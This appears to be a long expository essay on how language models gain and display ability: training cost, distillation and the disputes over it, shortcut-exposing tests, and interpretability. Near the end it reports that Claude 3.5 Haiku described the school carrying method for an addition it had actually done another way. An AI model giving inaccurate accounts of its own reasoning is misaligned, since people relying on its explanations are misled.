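The program that trains a language model can be short. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote nanoGPT, whose two main files have about 300 lines each. It can train a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in about four days on eight specialised processors. nanoGPT relies on a large library of other people's code, mainly for speed. In February 2026 Karpathy published microgpt, which uses no such library and trains a tiny model on a list of names with about 200 lines of code.

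Commercial developers use far more code than this, but Karpathy's programs show that the central method is simple. Learning from text was easy in the sense that a short set of instructions is enough to do it.

The method was still hard to find. The first neural networks that could learn date from the 1950s, a practical way to train networks with many layers became widely known only in 1986, and the design that nearly all language models use dates from 2017. Even then, few people expected that making such a network bigger and training it on more text would be enough to produce a general problem-solver.

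In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, explained why researchers overlook such methods. He described the same pattern across seventy years of AI, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Then general methods that could use much more computation, above all search and learning, overtook those programs. The lesson is bitter because the researchers' insight mattered less than they had hoped. Cyc's failure and the language models' success fit his account well.

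Language models fit Sutton's lesson less well if we ask where their common sense came from. The text they learn from is full of human knowledge, and Sutton said in a 2025 interview that this makes them a doubtful example of his lesson. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens of training text are roughly 225 billion words. An author writing a thousand words a day, 250 days a year, would need 900,000 years to write that much, about 450 times the work that went into Cyc. Hardly any of the people who wrote the text were writing for a machine, so OpenAI paid for almost none of their labour, but the short program would have had nothing to learn without it.

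OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The later stages of training also required people to write and rank examples. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for this when it first tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions in 2022, far fewer people than Cyc needed over the years.

Once a model exists, a solution can be cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that OpenAI's October results cost between $100 and $1,000 each on average. The hardest problems still cost much more. In September 2026 OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, only a week after starting work on it. This took very little human labour for such a difficult problem, but a great deal of computation. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports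 that the effort used roughly 10,000 AI agents and cost "millions of dollars".

### How much of the work people still do

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) argues that people solve most of every problem before a model starts on it. Roitblat calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt". He lists seventeen human contributions, including the training data, the number of layers in the network, the training task, the choice of problems and the prompt. He lists one machine contribution, adjusting values during training. He also describes a 2024 study in which a language model diagnosed patients better than doctors did. The researchers had spent a long time refining the prompt, so Roitblat credits the person who wrote it.

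Counting entries understates the machine's share. The number of layers is a single figure that a person chooses once, while training set GPT-3's 175 billion values, which hold all of the model's knowledge. The same few design choices also serve for every problem, so choosing the number of layers in OpenAI's model did not prove any part of the local smoothing conjecture.

The objection about prompts is stronger, but it applies only when the prompt contains the difficult part, as the persona prompt did in Jones and Bergen's experiment. Chandra and colleagues added numerical values to the problems so that software could mark the answers, and they supplied key references for some problems. The models still had to do the calculations without further help.

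Roitblat also made the testable prediction that models could repeat insights people had already published, but could not solve an insight problem that had no known answer. An insight problem is one that requires a new way of looking at it. His example is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, which leaves 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. The insight is that each domino covers one square of each colour. The two missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and the dominoes cannot cover them all.

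That prediction has failed. The auxiliary equation in the local smoothing proof plays the same kind of role as the colours on the chessboard, and no person had thought of it. The model may have found it through a great deal of trial and error, as people often do before an insight, but Roitblat claimed that such a system could not reach such an insight at all.

His argument holds up better for problems that nobody has yet stated precisely. He asks, for example, whether Venice should respond to climate change by building flood barriers or by raising the city. No program can mark the answer, and much of the difficulty is deciding what would count as a solution. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, raises a related doubt about the October results. He thinks they might be a step towards general intelligence,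 or might come from a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that would not work outside mathematics. He complains that OpenAI published too little about its method for anyone to tell.

Some evidence goes against the narrower reading. In May 2026, a model disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and OpenAI said that it was a general-purpose model with no special training for mathematics. The physics problems also went to models that anyone could use, and the answers were marked without Lean. But someone could check the answers to all of these problems, so we learn little from them about how well the same training works where checking is difficult.

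People also still choose most of the problems and supply many of the ideas. Axios reports that OpenAI applied its model to the fluid equations after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on closely related problems, publicly questioned whether the company had learned of the direction from his group's work. According to *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, a note on a Yeshiva University website, a passage in one of OpenAI's mathematical texts closely resembles part of a ten-year-old paper that the text does not cite. If both complaints are justified, the proofs are still new, but some of the credit for them belongs to people who were not named.

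Chandra and colleagues are impressed by the models' calculations but see a similar gap in physics. A calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and found a good question to ask about it. In their experience, models asked to propose problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting. When a problem proves too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier one that is just as interesting, and the models are not good at this. These are impressions from working with the models, and Chandra and colleagues did not try to measure them.

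## How much ability passes to a model that copies another

A language model can also learn by imitating another model instead of people. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the output of a "teacher" model, which is usually stronger. Researchers can use distillation to test directly how hard it is to imitate an ability, because the teacher already has the ability and they can measure how much of it the student acquires and how much work that takes.

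### How a student learns from a teacher

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the original form of distillation in 2015. In it, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns. If the teacher gives "cat" 60%, "kitten" 30% and "dog" 9% as the next word, the student learns all three figures, so it also learns which wrong answers are nearly right. Outsiders usually can't do this with a commercial model, because the company doesn't reveal enough of the probabilities. Nathan Lambert explains in his newsletter Interconnects that people now use "distillation" more loosely, to mean training on text that a stronger model has written.

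In this looser version, a developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, discards answers that fail some check, and trains the student to predict the rest word by word. The penalty is the one used in the first stage of ordinary training. *HEAL* (2026) gives it for a question q, the teacher's written reasoning r and its answer a:

L = −Σ log p(rₜ | q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) − Σ log p(aₖ | q, r, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁)

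The first sum covers every word of the reasoning and the second every word of the answer. A developer who copies only final answers has only the second sum, so the training never corrects the reasoning.

A student model can learn much more from a worked solution than from an answer alone. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so each carries at most 10 bits. At Shannon's rate of about five bits per word, a worked solution of 2,000 words carries 10,000 bits, as much as a thousand answers. Many of those bits concern the wording rather than the mathematics, but the solution also contains the method.

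A student model can do worse when it copies longer reasoning. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) trained a student with 8 billion parameters on 37 of a teacher's solutions, with different limits on the length of the written reasoning. On 18 hard tasks kept out of the training, the student succeeded 6% of the time if it had copied no reasoning, 11% with up to 1,000 characters, 44% with up to 1,500 and 17% with up to 3,000. The sample is tiny (44% is eight tasks), but the result suggests that a small model gains little from reasoning too long for it to keep coherent.

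### Copies of ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's makers claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own copies. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

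Paid raters compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good or better. But on standard tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the largest model scored 20% before it copied ChatGPT's conversations and 15% afterwards, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

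The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the model used one 13% of the time before it was trained to copy ChatGPT, and the copy with the most training used one 81% of the time. When ChatGPT answered the same questions again, it used a list 83% of the time, so the copy used lists almost as often as ChatGPT did. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% in the original model to 98% in the copy. When asked how one method of reinforcement learning improves on another, a copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

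Jones and Bergen's persona prompt changed how human a model seemed without changing its abilities, and training had much the same effect here. The raters had little time and no special knowledge, so they mistook confident, well-organised answers for correct ones.

Copying a narrower skill worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of Natural Questions, and trained the largest model on them. Its score rose from 20% to 27%, closing seven of the eleven points between it and ChatGPT. Some of this gain may have come from learning to answer briefly, since the test counts only exact matches, and the fall to 15% may partly reflect learning to answer at length.

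Starting from a larger model helped far more than adding copied text. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its abilities mainly from its first stage of training, and that a modest amount of later training only teaches it to use what it already knows. They thought a weak model would need a huge and varied collection of copied text, closer in scale to the first stage's data, to match ChatGPT in general. This is most plausible for facts, which a model can't work out for itself. They also said imitation could be very effective if the starting model was already strong, and later results support this.

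### Copying written reasoning

The copies of 2023 learned mostly from ordinary chat. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, along with smaller models that had learned from it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the original work began with reinforcement learning, which raised a model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% without any worked solutions to copy. (The paper reported 71.0% before it was revised.) At each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. R1 itself then needed several more stages of training.

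The students learned by imitation alone, from about 800,000 examples. In the same month, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* that far fewer examples could be enough. They collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and answer for each. They removed every question that either of two existing models could answer, then chose 1,000 of the rest to cover 50 subjects, favouring those with long solutions. Training a 32-billion-value model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors, or about seven processor-hours.

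The table compares their model, s1, with others of the same size and with R1. MATH500 consists of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond of doctoral-level science questions. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Solutions copied | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, made to think longer | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
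| Bespoke-32B, a student of R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's own student of R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 | – | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

On AIME 2024, s1 went from solving eight problems to 15, and to 17 when it reasoned for longer. Its teacher solved 18. The gain is large, but the test has only 30 problems, so a difference of two or three could easily be luck. The other two tests are larger and show the same trend. DeepSeek's student scored about seven points below R1 on AIME, though R1 has about twenty times as many adjustable values.

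The seven processor-hours do not include the training of Qwen2.5 or Gemini, the writing of 59,029 solutions, or the researchers' work in choosing among them. Choosing the solutions at random, or only by length or variety, lowered the AIME score by about 30% on average. Still, the ability took far longer to find, through 5.3 million attempts, than to pass on. The ease of copying an ability is therefore no evidence that it was easy to produce in the first place.

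### Whether the ability was already there

One explanation of s1 is that the starting model could already reason and the training only drew this out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the same experiment, takes this view, describing the ability as "latent in pretrained weights". This is plausible because a thousand solutions come to a few million words, while the developers of Qwen2.5, the starting model, had already trained it on 18 trillion tokens. Copying all 59,000 solutions gave no substantial improvement over copying the best thousand.

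The copied solutions didn't have to be right. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones on purpose, and their grading model marked only 53.6% of the thousand solutions correct. A model can learn to work at length and try again from right and wrong solutions alike, because both show a solver doing this. A student learning mathematics from them would have learned a good deal of false mathematics.

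Another sign is that s1 improved further with no extra training. When it was about to end its reasoning, the software blocked it and added the word "Wait". In one example, s1 had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" it reread the question, counted again and got three. This method raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, although using it too many times made the model repeat itself.

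The other explanation is that the student learns to do something it could not do before. The starting model had got all of the thousand questions wrong, and a majority vote over 64 of its attempts at each test problem failed to match s1. But the starting model may sometimes have solved problems on which the right answer lost the vote.

The teacher's strength also matters. Two groups each trained a 32-billion-parameter student on 17,000 solutions. The student trained on R1's solutions scored 63.3% on AIME, while the one trained on solutions from QwQ, a weaker model that itself scored 50.0%, scored 43.3%. This suggests that copying does more than switch on a fixed ability, though the two sets of solutions may have differed in other ways.

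If intelligence is the capacity to solve new problems, training made s1 more intelligent on either account. The student probably already had most of the necessary pieces and learned to combine and check them. Whether that counts as a new ability depends largely on how the term is defined. The dispute matters more for cost. If copying mainly draws out ability the model already has, most of the expense lies in the starting model, and the same thousand solutions should improve a weak model much less. The failures of 2023 fit this prediction, as does *MIND* (2026), which found that ordinary distillation often made a model with 1.5 billion values worse at tasks that differed slightly from those it had copied.

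### How students do on unfamiliar tasks

In *Interaction Scaling*, the student succeeded at about half as many tasks as the teacher, which is a rough measure of how much ability carries over. On 44 tasks unlike the training tasks, the teacher succeeded at 20, while the student succeeded at nine on one run and 11 on another. The student completed 14 tasks at least once across the two runs, or 70% of the teacher's total, but the teacher had only one try.

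A student can also inherit its teacher's weaknesses. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), a general student that copied a model specialised in science raised its score on the target task from 19.3 to 31.3. When the researchers first trained the teacher so heavily on that task that it did badly on other tasks, the student scored even higher on the target task but also did badly on the others.

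But students sometimes do better than their teachers on unfamiliar material. *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026) taught students basic forms of inference with abstract symbols and tested them on realistic problems in ordinary language. In one comparison, 13 of 16 students beat their teacher. The gains were mostly in a few kinds of task, such as choosing the likelier explanation of an event. The symbols may have helped by leaving out facts about the world, so the students copied the form of the inference without the teacher's assumptions about the subject.

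In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), distillation during the first stage of training improved prediction by up to 8.9% on unfamiliar text, compared with 4.3% on text like the training data. One teacher with only 0.7 billion parameters made its student 0.3% worse on familiar text but 1.6% better on unfamiliar text, so the student was not simply becoming a poorer version of the teacher.

These experiments used different tasks and mostly small models, so they don't give a single figure for how much of a teacher's ability passes to a student. A student with half its teacher's successes on new tasks does far better than it could by copying style alone, but testing it only on the tasks it had copied would not reveal the remaining gap.

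### Disputes over copied models

Companies regularly distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when rivals do it without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic called distillation legitimate in general, but said rivals could use it to acquire abilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them.

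OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* pointed out the irony of companies complaining about data theft after training on vast amounts of other people's writing. Anthropic later attributed a further 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American policy group SCSP.

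The companies especially want to protect their models' written reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an attempt to extract reasoning that the company hides from users. It explains that this reasoning can help others reproduce a model's abilities. That fits the results for s1, whose makers could read Gemini's reasoning because Google showed it to users at the time. Google soon began to hide it, and Lambert thinks it probably did so for fear of distillation.

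Sources disagree about how much the copying helped. In a September 2026 advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say that it greatly reduces their development time and costs. Lambert, who used other models' output in building the open model Olmo 3, disagrees. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimates that the other two companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which is substantial next to the 20 billion that Olmo 3 used in a comparable stage. But he adds that copied text sometimes makes a student worse for unforeseen reasons, so using it well takes research.

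The advisory names R1 as one of the models that DeepSeek trained with copied material. Copying can't account for all of R1's ability, because reinforcement learning rewarded the model's own attempts when they reached the right answer. Copying could still have improved the model that DeepSeek started that training with.

Researchers can sometimes detect copying from a model's output. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) presents a statistical test that identified six of seven known students of R1 and produced no false positives when R1 was removed from the list of candidate teachers. In a separate controlled experiment, the test's accuracy fell from 83% to 60% on teachers it had not been calibrated on. Even a reliable test would show only that a model had copied, not how much of its ability came from copying.

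### How far the copies trail the leaders

Many of the models in this dispute are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their adjustable values. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each model's lag at release as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. R1 was 130 days behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026 and the best open-weight model as of early December, was 64 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind. The lag also depends on the skill, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer one for computer security.

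We would expect a short lag if developers were copying, since they have to wait for a teacher model to appear and then spend a few months collecting its output and training on it. But companies that read the same research and follow a few months behind would show the same lag, and SCSP accepts that test scores alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. In its chart, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November 2025, so any copying in 2025 was not enough to stop the gap from growing.

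Copying also saves less work for the most advanced models. A model that learns by reinforcement has to make its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computation. Lambert points out that another model's output can't replace these attempts. A copier can start from a much better position, but it must still go through this stage. With enough further work, a student can overtake its teacher. Lambert's example is Claude Sonnet, which was ahead of the larger Opus model for a time even though, in his view, much of its strength came from distillation. Until it overtakes its teacher, the copier depends on somebody else having done the original work and made the result available.

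The next year may show more clearly how much copying has helped rivals keep up. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the amount of data copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. If copying was the main reason that rivals kept up, they should now fall further behind. This test will be imperfect because developers may also buy records of other people's conversations with the models, which is much harder to stop (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

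## Tests that separate ability from its appearance

The 2023 copies of ChatGPT impressed human raters with their style, but standard tests then showed that they were less capable than they had seemed. A system can also pass a standard test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. To check for this, researchers look for questions that a system with the ability would answer differently from one using the suspected trick.

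### Clever Hans and other shortcuts

In 1904, people in Germany hailed a horse called Clever Hans as the first thinking animal. He answered questions by tapping a hoof, and could apparently do sums, read a clock and name the composer of a piece of music. Mitchell tells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her talk at the AI conference NeurIPS 2025. Observers first suspected the trainer of signalling, but Hans could still answer when the trainer was away, and an official study declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who didn't know the answer, and Hans failed. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's expression changed slightly, which happened when he reached the right number. Pfungst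 couldn't suppress this change in his own expression even when he tried.

AI researchers call a rule like this a shortcut, because it gives right answers on a test without the ability the test was meant to measure. Pfungst had to take the cue away to expose Hans's shortcut. More questions, or harder ones, would not have exposed it, because a hard sum is no harder than an easy one for a horse that only watches faces.

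Image classifiers learn shortcuts too. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined one that was good at recognising horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs in its training data carried a tag naming their source, and the classifier had learned to look for the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

Language models can take another kind of shortcut, because the test questions, or very similar ones, may be in their training text. Mitchell complains that most AI studies report only how many answers were right and don't test whether the system still succeeds when someone changes an irrelevant detail.

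### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, who used the two books of sums to argue that faking addition is harder than doing it, also tried to design a test that a machine could not pass by using tricks. He disliked the Turing test because it rewards a machine for pretending to be someone and for dodging questions. In 2011 he proposed an alternative, which he developed with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. It uses pairs of sentences like Winograd's about the parade permit. One pair is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence ending in "too small". The solver has to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second.

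The two sentences differ by only one word, so a program that ignores that word must give the same answer to both and gets exactly half right. Levesque and his colleagues also ruled out sentences that could be solved by simple word association. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" would not qualify, because pills can't be pregnant. The solver chooses between two answers, so it cannot change the subject, and nobody has to judge how human it seems.

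At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58% of the first-round questions right, short of the 90% needed for the second round. Three years later, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported a score of 90.1% on 273 of the original questions, close to what people achieve. They started with RoBERTa, a language model that learned by filling gaps in text, and trained it further on about 40,000 new questions of the same type, which they had paid people online to write.

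Levesque had argued that anything able to answer such questions was very probably doing what we would call thinking in a person. RoBERTa could answer them, but it could not hold a conversation or write a sensible paragraph. In 2018, Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that word associations gave away the answers to 37 of the 273 questions. In one of these, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs much more often than they repair trees. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed the part of each sentence that a solver needs to settle the question. Models still did better than chance, so they must have been using other clues.

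The fixed format was also a weakness. Dennett's test for great cities fails if people in the city know about it beforehand, and RoBERTa had trained on 40,000 practice questions. A pass would have been better evidence of ability if the model had never practised on that kind of question, or if it could also do many other things. Unlike RoBERTa, today's language models meet the second condition.

### Defining a concept and using it

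Developers often test language models with examinations written for people. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) question this practice in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. An examination contains only a few of the possible questions about a subject, but it works for people because they misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

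Mancoridis and colleagues treat an understanding of a concept as a function *f* that marks every possible example as correct (1) or incorrect (0). The right understanding is *f*\*. A set of questions is a "keystone" if every *human* understanding that agrees with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A language model might agree with *f*\* on the whole keystone and differ elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. If it is common, a good exam result is weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a person.

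"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the sign that would show understanding in a person. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They also had to judge whether given examples fitted the concept. The paper gives the error rate for this task as 0.55, but on a scale where 1 means random guessing, so the models were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then, when asked, said that the word did not rhyme.

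In a second experiment, each model produced an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged its own work in a separate conversation. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases on average. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, points out that no people took the test. Students often memorise definitions to pass examinations and then can't apply them. The reply's objection to doubling error rates also has some merit, but it halves all three rates, and Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the one for judging examples.

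Without a human comparison, the claim that no person would show this pattern of right and wrong answers has little support. The results still support the more modest conclusion that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can use a concept. Anyone testing a model can therefore ask it to apply a concept as well as define it. The percentages are out of date, since all seven models are from early 2025 or before.

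### Apple's puzzles

Another way to change a question is to make it longer without changing how it is solved. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, did this with four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The same short procedure works for any number of disks, so a solver that can follow it should keep succeeding as the stack grows, while one that has only memorised small cases should fail on larger ones.

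Shojaee and colleagues ran reasoning models 25 times on each puzzle size and let them write up to 64,000 tokens. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, and began to fail at eight, which take 255. With larger stacks, its success rate fell to zero. As the models approached the size at which they failed, they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below the token limit. Giving them the procedure in the prompt did not help. In the River Crossing puzzle, where a small boat carries pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions, Claude failed with only three pairs, completing about four of the 11 moves required. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing solutions are rarer on the web, so the models had seen fewer of them in training. They conclude that the models' reasoning does not generalise beyond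 a certain complexity.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, points out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models got zero on puzzles that can't be solved. A follow-up study, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), confirms this. Lawsen also argues that the Tower of Hanoi results have more to do with the length of the answer than with reasoning. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move and adds the chance of a perfect solution for a solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

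| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 6 in 10¹⁵ |

The token limit makes 13 or more disks impossible, but as Lawsen concedes, most models failed well before that. Some stopped early and wrote that they were keeping the answer short. The last column suggests another explanation, the build-up of uncorrected slips that LeCun described, which can look like a sudden loss of ability. This can't fully explain the failures, because Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve. Early errors may also make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which measures how many simple steps models can carry out in a row, found that they make more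 mistakes when the text they are continuing contains their own earlier mistakes.

Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote one that worked, though Lawsen ran few trials. This is good evidence that the models knew the procedure, but not that they could have invented it, since the program is a standard textbook exercise. They could not reliably write out every move themselves. Most people would also slip somewhere in 1,023 moves, but Shojaee and colleagues did not test people.

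Later studies tried to separate these possibilities. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the procedure and has it write down the position after every move, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a failure to keep track of the disks. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) used the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a list of the legal moves at each turn, so it only had to pick one. No starting position needs more than 31 moves to solve, and the models were allowed 50, but none of them solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking often returned to positions it had already visited, and GPT-5-mini usually wandered until it ran out of moves. The models failed at planning, since neither impossible puzzles nor long answers can explain these results.

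Some of these failures have since disappeared. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), models such as Gemini 3.0 Pro now succeed at Blocks World, one of Apple's four puzzles, which involves rearranging stacked blocks. They work out which blocks are on top of each block they need, and clear the stacks one at a time. So the limit that Shojaee and colleagues found in Blocks World applied to the models of early 2025, and reasoning models in general can get past it.

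### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A system can also give right answers to every question of one kind without having found the rule behind them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions accurately because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity, which also applied to problems that Kepler's ellipses could not solve. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would get from Kepler's kind of knowledge to Newton's.

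Researchers trained a network with 109 million adjustable values on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in the data (R² > 0.9999). They then gave the network some examples of the force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. A network that already relied on this law should have needed few examples.

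The model predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions, and the program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same program found Newton's law from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the examples did not cause the failure.

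They found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games nearly always predicted legal moves, but on new tasks they tended to treat two different boards as the same if both allowed the same next moves. This is roughly what one would expect from networks trained only to predict moves. But the networks had still learned a good deal about the board. After learning to predict moves, one type of network could learn to tell which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the same type without that earlier training.

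In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) worked out why the orbit network had failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this poorly, and without accurate distances it could not compute the force. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added small random errors in training so that the network would learn to handle errors in its own predictions.

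One version of the network could use the last 100 positions. The dimensions of the ellipse could be read from its internal values almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. Another version could use only the last two positions, which are all that Newton's law requires. In that version, the force could be read almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999, and the dimensions of the ellipse less well. So this type of network can find Newton's law when it has no past orbit to fit a curve to.

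The version that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions because small errors affected it less. The ellipse is a good rule for predicting orbits, and it is a shortcut only when the task is to find the force. Newton's law has limits too, since it gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong. Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends on the range of new problems it is supposed to cover.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three general language models a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of them, without saying that the ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor. All three could surely have given Newton's law if asked for it, but they did not apply it to this problem.

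### Looking inside networks

Liu and colleagues used a probe, a simple formula for estimating a particular quantity from a network's internal values. A probe can show that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can test whether the network uses it by changing the internal values and seeing how this affects the output. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with an Othello network in 2022. When they altered the values that seemed to represent one square of the board, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board.

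Addition is one of the few tasks that researchers have traced in language models. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several models add using a "bag of heuristics". One neuron might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when it ends in a certain digit. Each neuron slightly favours some answers, and the correct one usually gets the most support. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates the total, another determines that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and the combined result is 95. Either method alone would lower the penalty for predicting a sum in a text. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school, so a model can misdescribe its method even when its answer is right.

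By Levesque's standard, this odd method still counts as adding, within its limits. Knowing the method also helps to predict where it will fail. A rough estimate and a last digit are enough to determine a two-digit answer, but they leave most of a ten-digit answer undetermined. A model does better on long numbers if it writes out the columns one by one, and it is then using something like the school method.

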